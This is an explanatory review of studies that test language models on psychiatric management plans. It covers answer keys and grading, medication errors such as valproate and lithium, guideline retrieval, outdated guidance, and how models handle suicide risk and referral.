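Nobody can call an answer an error without a standard to judge it by. The audit can detect when a model contradicts itself, but a model that recommends a bad treatment and also rates it highly will look consistent. For example, Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, had rated only 4% of its own recommendations below zero, but the other models had rated 15% of them below zero. GPT-3.5, the oldest model in the audit, never answered the open question with an option it had rated below zero. Claude Opus 5 contradicted itself most, in 14% of its recommendations across all the questions, because it suggested a wide range of treatments and rated many of them cautiously. A clinician who chose a model by this measure could easily choose the worse one.

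Flathers and colleagues acknowledge that their audit can't show what models ought to recommend. But they did treat a few judgments about treatment as settled. Their lists included lobotomy and conversion therapy to mark the bottom of the scale, and their two control vignettes only make sense if some people clearly need little or no treatment.

Psychiatrists may reasonably differ over whether a particular patient should try clozapine, but not over the need for a blood count before the first dose. Regulators can change the schedule for later tests, so a fair answer key would be strict about the first count and more flexible about the rest.

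Many questions in psychiatry have an answer that clinicians can agree on. Lamparth and colleagues wrote 203 basic questions, making those on triage and documentation ambiguous on purpose and designing the other 146 to have one correct answer each. A test can therefore separate ambiguous questions from those with one correct answer.

### Telling a justified departure from an error

A doctor who departs from a guideline needs a reason that applies to the patient. *Bound by law*, from MDDUS, a British organisation that defends doctors against claims, describes a GP who thought certain guidelines too aggressive and worried about over-treating healthy people. Medical experts found no logical basis for departing from the guidelines, which left the GP without a defence on liability. *NICE guidelines*, a commentary by the law firm Hill Dickinson, reports a similar case in which a judge ruled that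 a local NHS body's disagreement with NICE's advice on fertility treatment didn't by itself justify departing from it. That body was setting a funding policy, so the case is only a rough guide to what an individual doctor may do. In the United States, according to Kaul and Khurshid, a departure isn't in itself evidence of malpractice.

The same action can be a justified departure from a guideline in one plan and an error in another. NICE advises trying each antipsychotic for four to six weeks at its best dose. Suppose two plans both stop a man's antipsychotic after two weeks, one because he has painful muscle spasms that haven't settled on a lower dose, and the other because he still hears voices. The first plan is good care, but the second stops the drug too early. A checklist item such as "continues the drug for at least four weeks" would fail both.

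When a plan gives a reason for departing from a guideline, the grader has to check that the reason is true of the patient in the vignette and that it supports the departure. Language models can write a plausible reason for almost anything, so a marking scheme that accepted any stated reason would mostly reward fluent writing.

### Strict rules for some items and room for judgement on others

A sensible compromise is to score firm prohibitions and essential safety checks strictly, and to allow reasoned departures from everything else. Guidelines that mark recommendations as strong or weak already provide much of the information this requires. *Going from evidence to recommendations* explains that under GRADE, a widely used rating system, a weak recommendation means that informed patients' choices will vary with their values. It therefore makes little sense to fail a plan for omitting a weakly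 recommended treatment, since many informed patients would decline it.

A marking scheme for psychiatric plans might look like this:

| Type of item | Example | Departure without a reason | Departure with a sound reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm prohibition or safety check | No clozapine without a blood count first | The plan fails | The plan fails |
| Strong recommendation | Offer CBT for schizophrenia | Loses the mark | Keeps the mark |
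| Weaker recommendation | Consider arts therapies | Loses little or nothing | Keeps the mark |

Some prohibitions have exceptions, such as the two-specialist rule for valproate, and a plan that meets the exception hasn't broken the rule. The grader also can't sort the items by NICE's verbs alone, because some requirements come from other sources. Clozapine's safety rules require the blood count, and NICE points out that clinicians must follow the government's statutory guidance on safeguarding children and vulnerable adults. Someone therefore has to compile the strict list from several sources before the test begins, and keep it short enough that psychiatrists of different schools would accept every item.

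Bergamaschi and colleagues used a four-point scale that partly separates unsafe plans from those that only depart from a guideline. A plan gets a 4 if it matches the recommendation or chooses a sound alternative, such as an equivalent drug from the same class. It gets a 1 for a contraindicated treatment, an unsafe dose or a missed sign of a life-threatening condition. Nine primary care doctors wrote plans for 200 cases without AI help, and 50.5% of the plans got a 4 and only 2.0% got a 1. Most of the others left out tests or treatments, often in hospital or specialist cases outside these doctors' usual work. Counting only the plans that got a 4 would therefore make the doctors look far more dangerous than they were.

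The scale could understate serious errors in psychiatric plans. It gives "omitting routine monitoring" as an example of a minor deviation worth a 3, so a grader could give a 3 to a plan that starts clozapine without a blood count. The model that applied the scale is also largely untested on dangerous plans. Its scores matched physicians' scores on 89% of the 200 AI-written plans used to calibrate it, but the physicians had given only one of those plans a 1, the lowest score. Before using the scale, a psychiatric team would need to change it so that omitting essential blood tests scores a 1, then try it on plans with deliberate errors.

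## Medication errors, and whether supplying the guideline prevents them

Most of the items that belong on a strict list are drugs, since the wrong one can injure a patient within days. A guideline should also help most with drugs. NICE's guidelines name them, limit their use and give dates for blood tests, so a model that has the right page needs to remember much less. Researchers have tried supplying the guideline for bipolar disorder, either by pasting an excerpt into the prompt or by having software look up the relevant passages. Both methods brought the models' answers much closer to what experts or the guideline recommended. It's less clear that either keeps dangerous drugs out of the plan.

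### Five kinds of medication error

Medication errors fall into five rough classes, and NICE's bipolar guideline has advice that bears on each.

| Error | Example | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Contraindicated drug | Valproate for a woman who could become pregnant, without the required safeguards | Birth defects or lasting developmental problems in her child |
| Dangerous combination | Ibuprofen for a patient on lithium, with no extra tests | Lithium rises to a toxic level |
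| Wrong dose | Lamotrigine, a mood stabiliser, increased too quickly | A rash that can become life-threatening |
| Missing monitoring | Lithium with no blood tests | Nobody notices toxicity or kidney damage |
| Poor but tolerable choice | Lamotrigine as the first drug for bipolar depression, when the patient hasn't asked for it | Slower or weaker relief |

The table lists the errors roughly from most to least harmful, but the order can change with the patient. A missed lithium test can be fatal, whereas someone who takes two antipsychotics for a week while switching between them will probably not be harmed.

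Drug combinations are hard to check with a model because it needs the full list of what the patient takes, including anything bought without a prescription. NICE tells clinicians to warn patients on lithium against over-the-counter anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen. If a doctor prescribes one, the patient should take it regularly, not as needed, and have monthly checks until the lithium level is stable.

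The amount supplied can be wrong even when the daily dose is right. When the risk of suicide is high, NICE asks prescribers to consider how toxic a drug is in overdose and whether to limit the quantity. A plan could include every recommended blood test for lithium and still give a suicidal patient a three-month supply, enough for a fatal overdose.

### Valproate for a 29-year-old woman

Suppose a 29-year-old woman with bipolar disorder becomes manic. She recently stopped olanzapine after gaining weight rapidly on it, and now takes no medication. Her GP asks a language model what to try next. The model suggests valproate, with a blood count, liver tests and advice to use contraception.

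The tests are correct. NICE recommends both, along with a weight measurement, before starting valproate, after six months and then every year. But valproate comes much too early. When a patient can't tolerate the first antipsychotic for mania, NICE's next step is another antipsychotic. If that doesn't work well enough, the clinician considers adding lithium, and considers valproate only if lithium fails or doesn't suit her.

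The plan also breaks three rules. GPs should not start valproate for bipolar disorder, and this GP should refer her urgently to a specialist. Because she is under 55, the two-specialist rule applies. Because she could become pregnant, she also needs the Pregnancy Prevention Programme. Contraception advice is only a small part of that programme, in which a clinician also explains the risks and both of them sign a form every year.

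*Valproate*, a guidance page from Britain's medicines regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), explains the reasons for these rules. About one in nine babies whose mothers take valproate during pregnancy has a birth defect, such as spina bifida. Three or four children in ten may have problems with early development, which can be severe and permanent.

If she were already taking valproate, "Stop valproate today" would also be an error. NICE advises women in that position to come off it gradually under medical supervision, and the MHRA warns patients not to stop without a specialist's advice. A plan that named valproate as a last resort, subject to all these conditions, would be correct.

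### GPT-4's lists for ten patients with depression

A model can identify the right drug and still recommend a bad one, as an early test shows. In 2023, Roy Perlis of Massachusetts General Hospital gave GPT-4 ten vignettes about choosing an antidepressant, five times each. He compared its answers with an expert consensus on the best and worst drugs for each patient.

In 38 of the 50 runs (76%), GPT-4's top choices included at least one drug that the experts considered optimal. In 24 runs (48%), the drugs it called optimal or good included at least one that the experts considered poor or contraindicated. GPT-4 named several drugs in each run, and the two counts total 62 across 50 runs. At least 12 runs must therefore have included both an optimal drug and one they considered poor or contraindicated, and a grader who checked only for an optimal drug would have passed them.

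GPT-4 included an optimal drug in all five runs for seven patients, in none for two, and in only some for one, so running the vignettes again wouldn't have exposed most of the misses. Its explanations also gave little sign of them, since they relied on rules of thumb that psychiatrists commonly use, such as avoiding drugs that had already failed.

This test is out of date because it used GPT-4, which OpenAI has long since replaced. It also included only ten patients and did not supply the model with a guideline.

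### Prescribing for 300 hospital patients

*PsychBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used the records of 300 real patients from three psychiatric hospitals in China instead of vignettes. Sixteen models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, chose from a list of 34 drugs. The correct answer was whatever the patient was taking on discharge.

The models' first choice matched the psychiatrists' in only 10.6% of cases on average, and the best result was 15.7%. By a looser measure, the models' lists covered an average of 36.3% of the discharge prescription.

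These low scores are weaker evidence of poor drug choices than they seem. The models saw the patient's history and the first examinations after admission, while the psychiatrists could try a drug, watch the patient's response and switch drugs before discharge. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the discharge drugs aren't the only reasonable answer. The list also contained several drugs of the same type, so a model could choose a sensible alternative and score nothing.

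Their analysis of the errors is more useful:

| Type of error | Share of medication errors |
|---|---|
| Treatment that conflicts with the patient's current condition | 33% |
| Overtreatment | 24% |
| Too little caution about side effects | 18% |
| Ignoring earlier treatment | 14% |
| Errors in combining drugs | 6% |
| Basic errors in using a drug | 4% |

The most common type often involved an antidepressant for a patient with obvious mania or psychosis, which can make either worse. The models rarely got basic facts about a drug wrong. More often they misjudged the patient, and a guideline can't fully correct that. NICE's advice to consider stopping antidepressants in mania helps only if the model has recognised the mania. (The percentages are shares of the errors found, so they don't show how often the models made one.)

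Asking the models to reason step by step made the results slightly worse, with first-choice matches falling from 10.65% to 9.15%. The models summarised the patient's past treatment accurately, and sometimes noted that a drug had worked poorly, but then recommended it again. Newer models trained to reason at length may not do this.

Wang and colleagues also had 60 psychiatrists complete clinical tasks with and without a model's help. With help, junior psychiatrists' scores for choosing the right medication rose by 14%, but there was almost no change in how closely anyone's prescriptions followed guidelines. They think adherence didn't improve because the model lacks reliable knowledge of the guidelines, and they suggest giving it the relevant text.

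### A guideline excerpt in the prompt

The simplest way to supply a guideline is to paste part of it into the prompt. *Clinical decision support for bipolar depression using large language models* (Perlis, Goldberg and colleagues, 2024) tested this with GPT-4 Turbo on 50 vignettes of bipolar depression. A computer program generated the fictional patients, using treatment patterns from real health records.

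Three specialists, each with more than 20 years' experience of mood disorders, listed the five best and five worst drugs to try next for every patient. The researchers treated the drug with the best average rank as optimal. They counted a drug as poor if any specialist had listed it among the worst.

The prompt included the US Department of Veterans Affairs' 2023 bipolar guideline's section on treating depression. The researchers ran each vignette 20 times, changing only the patient's sex and race, and then repeated the test without the guideline. They also surveyed 27 clinicians who treated bipolar disorder, including 10 psychiatrists and 12 psychiatric nurse practitioners.

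| | GPT-4 Turbo with the guideline | GPT-4 Turbo alone | Community clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked the optimal drug first | 50.8% | 23.4% | 23.0% |
| Optimal drug in the top three | 84.4% | 72.4% | 49.0% |
| Optimal drug in the top five | 94.9% | 90.6% | 58.4% |
| At least one poor drug in the top five | 12.0% | 10.8% | 22.0% |

Supplying the guideline excerpt more than doubled the share of answers in which GPT-4 Turbo ranked the optimal drug first. The model usually included that drug among its five suggested drugs even without the excerpt, so the excerpt mainly improved the order.

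Supplying the guideline did not measurably reduce how often the model recommended poor drugs. Perlis and colleagues suggest that including it makes contraindicated recommendations less likely, citing the drop from 48% in the 2023 test. But in their own comparison, the same model listed a poor drug slightly less often without the guideline than with it, so the drop must have other causes, such as the newer version of GPT-4, the different patients or the different scoring. A guideline excerpt on bipolar depression mostly explains what treats it, which may be little help when a drug is a bad choice because of the patient's other illnesses.

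The model still listed a poor drug about half as often as the clinicians did, with or without the guideline. This suggests that models could improve on ordinary care, although the clinicians were volunteers from a training course and may not be typical. "Poor" also covers a wide range, from a dangerous drug to one that a single specialist disliked.

The three specialists agreed little with one another, with kappa between pairs ranging from 0.10 to 0.22. The guided model reached 0.31 with their combined ranking, but an average of three opinions is easier to match than any one of them, so the higher kappa doesn't show that the model prescribes better than the specialists. Because the specialists disagreed, a model could also miss the "optimal" drug and still match the choice of one of the three.

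When given the guideline, GPT-4 Turbo did somewhat worse for Black women than for white men with identical histories. Perlis and colleagues saw no obvious reason why the guideline would cause this and thought it might be due to chance, but they recommend checking for such differences before and after a tool like this is put into use.

### How retrieval works

Pasting works when somebody already knows which pages the patient needs. Retrieval hands that job to software. In a typical system:

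1. The developers split the guideline into short passages and label each with its section.
2. A small model converts each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. When a clinician asks a question, the system converts it in the same way and ranks the passages by how close they are to it. Many systems also give credit for shared words.
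4. The system places the best few passages in the prompt, usually with an instruction to rely on them.
5. The language model writes its answer.

A common measure of closeness is the cosine similarity between the question's numbers, q, and the passage's numbers, p:

similarity = (q · p) ÷ (|q| × |p|)

The top of the fraction multiplies each number in one list by the matching number in the other and adds the results. The bottom adjusts for the size of the numbers. A score near 1 means the question and the passage are about similar things, and a score near 0 means they have little in common. The score doesn't show whether the passage is correct, current or right for the patient.

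The search has to find the right passage, and the model has to apply it properly. If the search succeeds for 90% of questions and the model applies the passage properly in 90% of those, the whole process works for only 81% of questions.

### A Canadian chatbot for bipolar disorder

In *A Chatbot for the Management of Bipolar Disorder* (2026), Canadian researchers built a retrieval system around the 2018 guidelines of the Canadian Network for Mood and Anxiety Treatments and the International Society for Bipolar Disorders. The system used Llama 3.3 70B, which anyone can download. A smaller model first sorted each question by topic, such as mania or bipolar II disorder, to narrow the search.

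The researchers wrote 21 vignettes, three for each main section of the guidelines. Six psychiatrists who knew the guidelines well, some of whom had co-written them, each wrote one question about each vignette, 126 in total. The psychiatrists saw two answers side by side, one from the retrieval system and one from Llama alone, without being told which was which.

| Agreement with the guidelines | With retrieval | Llama alone |
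|---|---|---|
| Fully consistent | 63.5% | 19.0% |
| Minor deviation or omission | 28.6% | 42.9% |
| Major deviation | 7.9% | 38.1% |

Major deviations fell by about four-fifths with the retrieval system, a much clearer gain than from pasting in the guideline. All six psychiatrists rated the retrieval system higher overall. These results are probably the strongest evidence so far that supplying a guideline improves psychiatric treatment advice.

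The comparison favours retrieval, though, because the psychiatrists graded both versions against a document that only one of them could look up. Llama without retrieval lost marks if its advice fitted NICE's guideline but not the Canadian one. Much stronger models than Llama 3.3 were available by 2026, and they might gain less from retrieval. A major deviation isn't necessarily dangerous, so the table doesn't show how many harmful prescriptions retrieval prevented.

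The graders also varied a great deal. The strictest psychiatrist called eight of the system's 21 answers correct and six wrong, while the most lenient called 18 correct and none wrong.

### When the search finds the wrong passage

Six of the Canadian system's ten major deviations seem to have happened because its search didn't find enough of the right text. Two of the six concerned an adolescent with mania. The question gave the patient's age as a number, and the search often failed to connect it with the section on young people unless the question also contained a word like "adolescent". The researchers had told Llama to take age into account, but the search had given it only the advice for adults.

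A search could easily miss the valproate rules in the same way. A question about "a 29-year-old woman with mania" contains neither "under 55" nor "pregnancy", so the search might return the passage on treating mania but not the box of restrictions.

The search is also harder before a diagnosis. Bergamaschi and colleagues found that their system had more trouble finding the right guidance when the patient's symptoms could fit many conditions. If a woman complains only of poor sleep, the search may give the model advice on insomnia but not the guideline on depression.

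Bergamaschi and colleagues also gave Gemini models the reference text directly, and condensed excerpts consistently produced better answers than full articles. In PsychBench, too, medication scores fell as the patient's record grew longer.

Supplying extra text can make answers worse. *When Retrieval Helps* (Oh and Kim, 2026) tested retrieval on questions from people seeking mental health advice. Retrieving passages for every question made the answers more specific but lowered their overall quality and added safety failures. Retrieving only when the question seemed to need it avoided the extra harm. These weren't requests for management plans, and a prescriber's question will more often need a guideline, but more text may not always improve the answer.

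### When the guideline is out of date

Old guidelines stay online for years. The Lampard Inquiry's website, for example, has a copy of NICE's bipolar guideline from 2020. That version restricts valproate for women and girls but predates the rule for everyone under 55. The copy is marked "OBSOLETE", but a system that splits it into passages could keep the paragraph on valproate and lose the warning.

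Even NICE's current guidelines can lag behind advice from the medicines regulator, the MHRA. In September 2024, the MHRA advised men on valproate and their partners to use effective contraception. About five in 100 children whose fathers took valproate in the three months before conception may have developmental conditions, although the data can't show that the drug is the cause. NICE updated its bipolar guideline to match in September 2025, so for about a year, a system that correctly retrieved NICE's latest text would have left this advice out.

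The same thing may now be happening with depression. In October, the MHRA (2026) announced new and updated patient information for antidepressants after a major safety review. A system that has only NICE's 2022 depression guideline can't pass on the new information.

Without retrieval, models often give outdated advice. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about recommendations that had changed between editions of guidelines from across medicine. GPT-5 chose the current advice 70.7% of the time and the superseded advice 15.1% of the time. Accuracy declined gradually for newer guidelines, with no sudden drop at the end of a model's training data. A recent training date therefore doesn't guarantee recent advice, perhaps because the training text contains fewer discussions of new guidelines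 than of old ones.

Search tools only partly fixed this. Their effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of about 3% to a gain of about 14%, depending on the test. Bergamaschi and colleagues found that web search raised Gemini's adherence to newly updated advice by 4.6 percentage points, but the models still did much better when the researchers gave them the right text.

Developers can show how old a guideline is. *SentryLine* (2026) describes a system for cancer care that checks whether its answers are current and adds a note when a guideline has changed. A psychiatric version could check each passage against NICE's list of updates, but it would also need to follow the MHRA's announcements.

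Two current guidelines can also conflict. *ARCagent* (2026), which concerns chronic fatigue syndrome, warns that ordinary retrieval returns the most relevant passage without mentioning that another authority disagrees. A system with both NICE's and the APA's depression guidelines could recommend an antidepressant for a mild case or advise against starting with one, depending on which passage matched the question better. It would be safer to show both and name the country each applies to.

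### When the guideline has no answer

A guideline can't cover every patient. In one of the Canadian vignettes, the chatbot suggested risperidone after paliperidone, another antipsychotic, had failed. The guideline doesn't mention that the body turns risperidone into paliperidone, but one psychiatrist marked the suggestion as inaccurate for this reason, since the patient would largely be trying the same drug again.

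The researchers regard this as a mismatch between the system, which was meant only to follow the guideline, and what the psychiatrist expected of it. But the psychiatrist's objection is the one that matters to the patient. Llama may well have been able to identify how the two drugs are related, but the prompt told it to use only the retrieved text. That restriction reduces invented advice but also discourages the model from using sound information from elsewhere.

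A safer instruction might let the model add such knowledge as long as it marks which statements don't come from the guideline, so that the prescriber could check those more carefully. The Canadian study didn't test this.

### When the model misapplies the right passage

A system can retrieve the right guideline text and still produce an incorrect plan. One Canadian vignette combined bipolar depression with anxiety. The guideline lists olanzapine with fluoxetine as an option for patients with anxiety, but its main table for bipolar depression ranks the combination second-line. The retrieval system sometimes left the combination out, probably because of that table. None of its six answers to this vignette was fully correct, while Llama without retrieval got two right.

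Newer models make simpler mistakes as well. *RxEval* (2026), a test of prescribing across medicine, gives examples in which GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro overlooked an allergy or a current medication stated in the record. In others, they failed to infer from blood results that the patient's kidneys were impaired and the prescription needed to change. These examples were selected to show failures, so they don't show how common such errors are.

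Errors in applying a guideline would matter a great deal with lithium, which the kidneys remove from the body. NICE recommends checking lithium levels more often when kidney function declines over two or more tests. A model could retrieve and quote that passage accurately, yet fail to detect such a decline in a patient's last two results.

Fixed rules could prevent some of these errors without a language model. The Canadian researchers suggest combining retrieval with such rules, like those in an existing web tool based on their bipolar guideline. Ordinary prescribing software could block any new valproate prescription for someone under 55 until two specialists had signed off on it, whatever the model had retrieved. Somebody would have to keep the rules current. In February 2025, for instance, the MHRA confirmed that men already taking valproate don't need a second specialist's review, so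 a rule that blocked their repeat prescriptions could interrupt treatment they need.

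## Risk assessment and referral

Prescribing software can block a dangerous drug, but it won't catch a plan that never mentions suicide, so a person has to notice the omission. Published tests of language models rarely check for it. They mostly compare a model's rating of how much danger a patient is in with a person's rating. Models have become fairly good at this, but it's much less clear whether their plans would include advice to ask about suicide in the first place when written for a GP.

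### What a plan should do about risk

Suppose a 34-year-old woman sees her GP four days after taking an overdose. She left the emergency department before seeing a mental health professional. Her partner comes with her and answers most of the questions. They have two small children. The GP asks a language model for a management plan.

The plan should start with seeing her alone. NICE says staff should ask people who self-harm about domestic abuse, violence and exploitation at the earliest opportunity, and in private where appropriate. The GP then needs to know whether she still thinks about suicide, what she intended by the overdose, what tablets she has at home, whether she has thought of harming anyone else, and whether the children are safe. If she is depressed, clinicians should not withhold treatment because of suicide risk and should consider more frequent contact, according to the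 NICE criteria reproduced in Primary Care Notebook's *Referral criteria from primary care*.

She also needs a safety plan, a short written guide to getting through a crisis. NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide* (2025), guidance for mental health practitioners, gives a six-step example covering her warning signs, ways of coping that have worked before, people and places that distract her, people she can ask for help, professional contacts, and ways to make her surroundings safer. A language model can supply these headings but not her answers. If it fills them in with "go for a walk" and "talk to your partner", the plan looks finished even though nobody has found out whether she is afraid of her partner.

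"Refer to mental health services" is also inadequate, because the GP still has to work out which service and how soon. A clearer instruction would be "Phone the crisis team now, ask them to assess her today, and ring her tomorrow morning to check that they did." When there are continuing safety concerns, NICE sets a limit of 48 hours after the psychosocial assessment for the first aftercare. This woman hasn't had that assessment, so a plan that only offers aftercare "within 48 hours" leaves out a necessary first step.

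### Why the typical error is an omission

A model could write a plan for the GP that includes a medication review, CBT, a helpline number and a referral, each of which might be right for the patient. The plan would still be bad if it didn't include seeing her without her partner, but a grader looking only for false statements would pass it.

There is some evidence that models are weaker at risk assessment than at other clinical tasks. *The Digital Mirror* (Cavalera, Frisone and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 study in which Umutlu and colleagues compared ChatGPT-4 with physicians on psychiatric cases. ChatGPT-4 was good at organising a case, listing possible diagnoses and suggesting treatments, but it fell short in in-depth interviewing, risk assessment and monitoring side effects. All three weak areas require the clinician to ask about or check something that the case description leaves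 out. The summary is one sentence long and gives no scores or number of cases, so it doesn't show how large the difference was.

Test vignettes can easily hide a model's failure to ask about suicide or violence. If a vignette mentions that the patient has planned an overdose, the model only has to respond to that information. If it mentions that she denies suicidal thoughts, there may seem to be little left to ask, though NHS England warns practitioners not to take a denial at face value. To test for omissions, researchers need some vignettes that don't mention suicide or violence, and an answer key that gives credit for raising them.

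### GPT-3.5's low estimates of suicide risk

The best-known finding about language models and suicide, that ChatGPT underestimates the risk, comes from 2023 and applies to GPT-3.5. *Suicide Risk Assessments Through the Eyes of ChatGPT-3.5 Versus ChatGPT-4* (Levkovich and Elyoseph, 2023) tested both models on four versions of a vignette about a woman. The versions varied whether she felt like a burden to others and whether she felt cut off from them, two feelings that one theory of suicide treats as central. The researchers gave each version to each model three times and compared the ratings with those of 379 mental health professionals in an earlier study.

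| Average rating of the risk of a suicide attempt (1 to 7) | Neither feeling strong | Feels cut off | Feels like a burden | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 2.3 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4, May 2023 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| GPT-3.5, May 2023 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| GPT-3.5, March 2023 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

The March version of GPT-3.5 gave three of the four versions of Jane the same score. On average, it rated the risk 1.21 standard deviations lower than the professionals did, and the May version rated it 0.83 lower. The May version underestimated the risk most for the Jane in most danger. GPT-4's average risk rating was almost identical to the professionals', but it rated Jane's suicidal thoughts and mental pain higher than they did.

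The underestimate had largely disappeared by the summer of 2023, at least for Jane, but it still appears in later summaries. The abstract of Omar and colleagues' 2024 review, for instance, lists potential underestimation of suicide risk as a limitation of language models in general. A 2026 review, *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, describes another early difference between the two models: GPT-4 adequately recognised how a history of depression and access to weapons combine to raise the danger, but GPT-3.5 didn't.

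GPT-4's match with the professionals offers limited reassurance because it concerns one fictional woman, and the professionals' average rating is an opinion with no outcome to check it against. Their ratings also varied widely, with a standard deviation of at least one point in every version.

### Suicide, partner violence and substance misuse

*Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment* (Vowels, Vohra and colleagues, April 2026) reports a much broader test, though also of models that are now old. In it, 180 people recruited online answered detailed questions about a past experience of suicidal thoughts or self-harm (52 people), partner violence (50) or substance misuse (78). The researchers turned each person's answers into a vignette set in the present, with some help from GPT-4 on style. They then asked GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet to identify the type of risk, rate its severity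 as none, low, medium or high, and suggest immediate actions and follow-up questions.

Both models identified the type of risk in all 180 vignettes, but the vignettes made this easy. One describes Claire, who often has suicidal thoughts, has vague plans to overdose or jump, and burns and hits herself about once a week. No vignette was designed to combine two types of risk, though real patients often have more than one.

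Severity was harder. The correct answer was the person's own rating of the highest risk they had faced.

| Agreement with the person's own rating | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 80% (kappa 0.84) | 78% (kappa 0.81) |
| Partner violence | 88% (kappa 0.90) | 86% (kappa 0.88) |
| Substance misuse | 83% (kappa 0.85) | 79% (kappa 0.82) |

Agreement was lowest for suicide, where GPT-4's rating differed from the person's own in about ten of the 52 cases. Vowels and colleagues don't report whether GPT-4 rated the risk too high or too low in those cases, which matters more for safety than the percentage. Overrating the risk would take up some clinicians' time, but underrating it could lead to deaths. The kappas are higher than the raw agreement, which is impossible for ordinary kappa, so they are presumably weighted. Values this high suggest that most disagreements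 were by a single grade, though that could still mean rating a "high" risk as "medium".

The answers used to score the models are also unreliable, because people can misjudge their own danger, especially when looking back. The study had no clinicians to compare with either the models or the participants. The 111 participants who were shown vignettes based on their own lives rated the accuracy at only 3.16 out of 5, so some of the models' "errors" may be correct readings of an inaccurate vignette. Of these participants, 86.5% agreed with the actions the model suggested. That is encouraging, but they were judging what the model wrote, and few patients would know which question a clinician should have added.

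### The questions a chatbot skipped

Vowels and colleagues' last experiment gives more direct evidence on omissions. They built a system around Amanda, a therapy chatbot that runs on GPT-4o. A second copy of GPT-4o monitored the conversation for signs of danger. When it found any, a third took over and asked a fixed list of questions based on established assessment tools. Research assistants played the users, following 40 of the real cases.

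Every conversation ended with a goodbye and a suggested solution, but some omitted required questions. The chatbot asked all the required questions about suicide and self-harm, 95% of those about partner violence and 87% of those about substance misuse.

The gaps came from replies that are kind and sensible when read one at a time. When one user said she didn't feel safe in her relationship, the chatbot responded with sympathy, asked what might help her feel safer, and never returned to the remaining questions. Several others said they no longer used drugs or alcohol, and the chatbot dropped its questions about how often they had used them, even when they hadn't said how long ago they stopped.

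The perfect coverage for suicide is encouraging, but it depended on giving the model a list. Without one, Schmidgall and colleagues' untrained intake model missed at least one critical topic in nearly every interview. Vowels and colleagues recommend a hard check that stops the system from moving on until it has asked every required question, which ordinary software could enforce. Software could also withhold a written plan from the GP if it lacked an entry for suicide, harm to others or safeguarding, though this check would not assess the quality of the entries.

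### Young people in a psychiatric emergency

*Potential of ChatGPT in youth mental health emergency triage* (Thotapalli, Yilanli and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of GPT-4 with two nurse practitioners on 22 vignettes of calls from worried carers. The vignettes covered psychosis, suicidal thoughts, substance misuse, extreme anxiety and violent behaviour. ChatGPT wrote the first drafts and clinicians corrected them. The researchers dropped one vignette because the clinicians disagreed about it too much. In August and September 2024, they asked GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and the original GPT-4 to judge each patient's risk, whether they needed admission, and how urgently somebody should see them.

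The models agreed well with the nurses, with weighted kappas of 0.77 for admission, 0.78 for risk and 0.76 for urgency. They recommended admission for every patient the nurses would have admitted and for some the nurses would have sent home. The abstract lists four of these unnecessary admissions, but the discussion lists four for GPT-4o mini and two for the original GPT-4. GPT-4o had none.

The models missed no admissions, the result a hospital would most want to see, but this finding rests on very few cases. The models recommended admission in about 27% of cases, or roughly six of the 21 vignettes. Since these included everyone the nurses would have admitted, the nurses can hardly have chosen admission for more than six. By the formula for studies that find no harmful plans, six successes out of six are compatible with a true miss rate as high as 39%. The comparison also relied on the judgment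 of only two nurses, and the vignettes may have suited the models because a model from the same family had drafted them.

Three psychiatrists separately scored the models' answers from 1 to 3, and all three models scored lower for completeness than for accuracy or clarity. GPT-4o's answer about Emily, a 17-year-old who hears whispers and sees shadows, suggests why. It rated her risk as moderate, advised an evaluation by a psychiatrist or psychologist within one to two weeks, and listed changes that should bring the appointment forward. The time limit and the list make this better than many referrals. But the answer didn't suggest asking whether she takes drugs or what the whispers tell her to do, and two weeks is far too long to wait if they are telling her to hurt herself.

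### Referral that is too low or too late

A plan can delay treatment by sending a patient to the wrong level of care, such as a counsellor when they need a crisis team, or by sending them to the right service too late. NICE recommends urgent referral for a depressed patient in immediate danger, so "refer to psychiatry" with no date is inadequate, even though it names the right specialty.

Vague conditions cause many of the problems. "Seek help if symptoms worsen" leaves the patient to decide what counts as worse, often when they are least able to judge. NHS England notes that suicidal impulses can shift within minutes, so a plan also needs instructions for the hours before the next appointment. A grader should compare the plan's time limit with the one in the answer key and treat a missing time limit as a separate error, because the clinician may assume that the matter can wait.

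Martinengo and colleagues analysed nine commercial chatbots and found that none responded adequately to high-risk crises, according to the 2026 review of chatbots and suicide risk. These chatbots offer support to the public and don't write plans for doctors, so the finding is weak evidence of how a current model would advise a GP.

### Referring everyone

The opposite error is to recommend a specialist for every patient. It looks safe, and it protects a model's score in any test that counts only missed emergencies. Suppose that a service sees 1,000 people with depression, of whom 20 need urgent referral:

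| Advice | Urgent patients referred | Other patients referred | Share of referrals that are urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refer everyone | 20 of 20 | 980 of 980 | 2% |
| Refer selectively | 18 of 20 | 49 of 980 | 27% |

The first model never misses an emergency, but its advice doesn't help the GP judge who needs urgent care, because a patient's chance of needing it is 2% both before and after the GP reads the advice. The crisis team also has to assess 980 extra people, which delays care for the 20 who need it. The second model misses two people, either of whom could die, so it isn't safe to rely on alone, but it does help the GP decide whom to worry about.

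Needless referral can also harm the patient directly. NHS England points out that fear of being sent to hospital often stops people from disclosing suicidal feelings. If a GP calls an ambulance because a patient mentions a passing thought of death, the patient may not disclose such thoughts again.

Current models may well refer or admit patients too readily. In Flathers and colleagues' audit, two-thirds of responses to clinicians told them to consult a professional, which is little help to a GP who is already treating the patient. *ChatGPT Clinical Use in Mental Health Care* notes that ChatGPT also tends to suggest more kinds of help at once than mental health professionals do. Thotapalli and colleagues, however, found only a handful of unnecessary admissions. Their study also shows how to test for the problem, because its vignettes included patients who could safely stay at home, so a model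 that admitted everyone would have scored badly.

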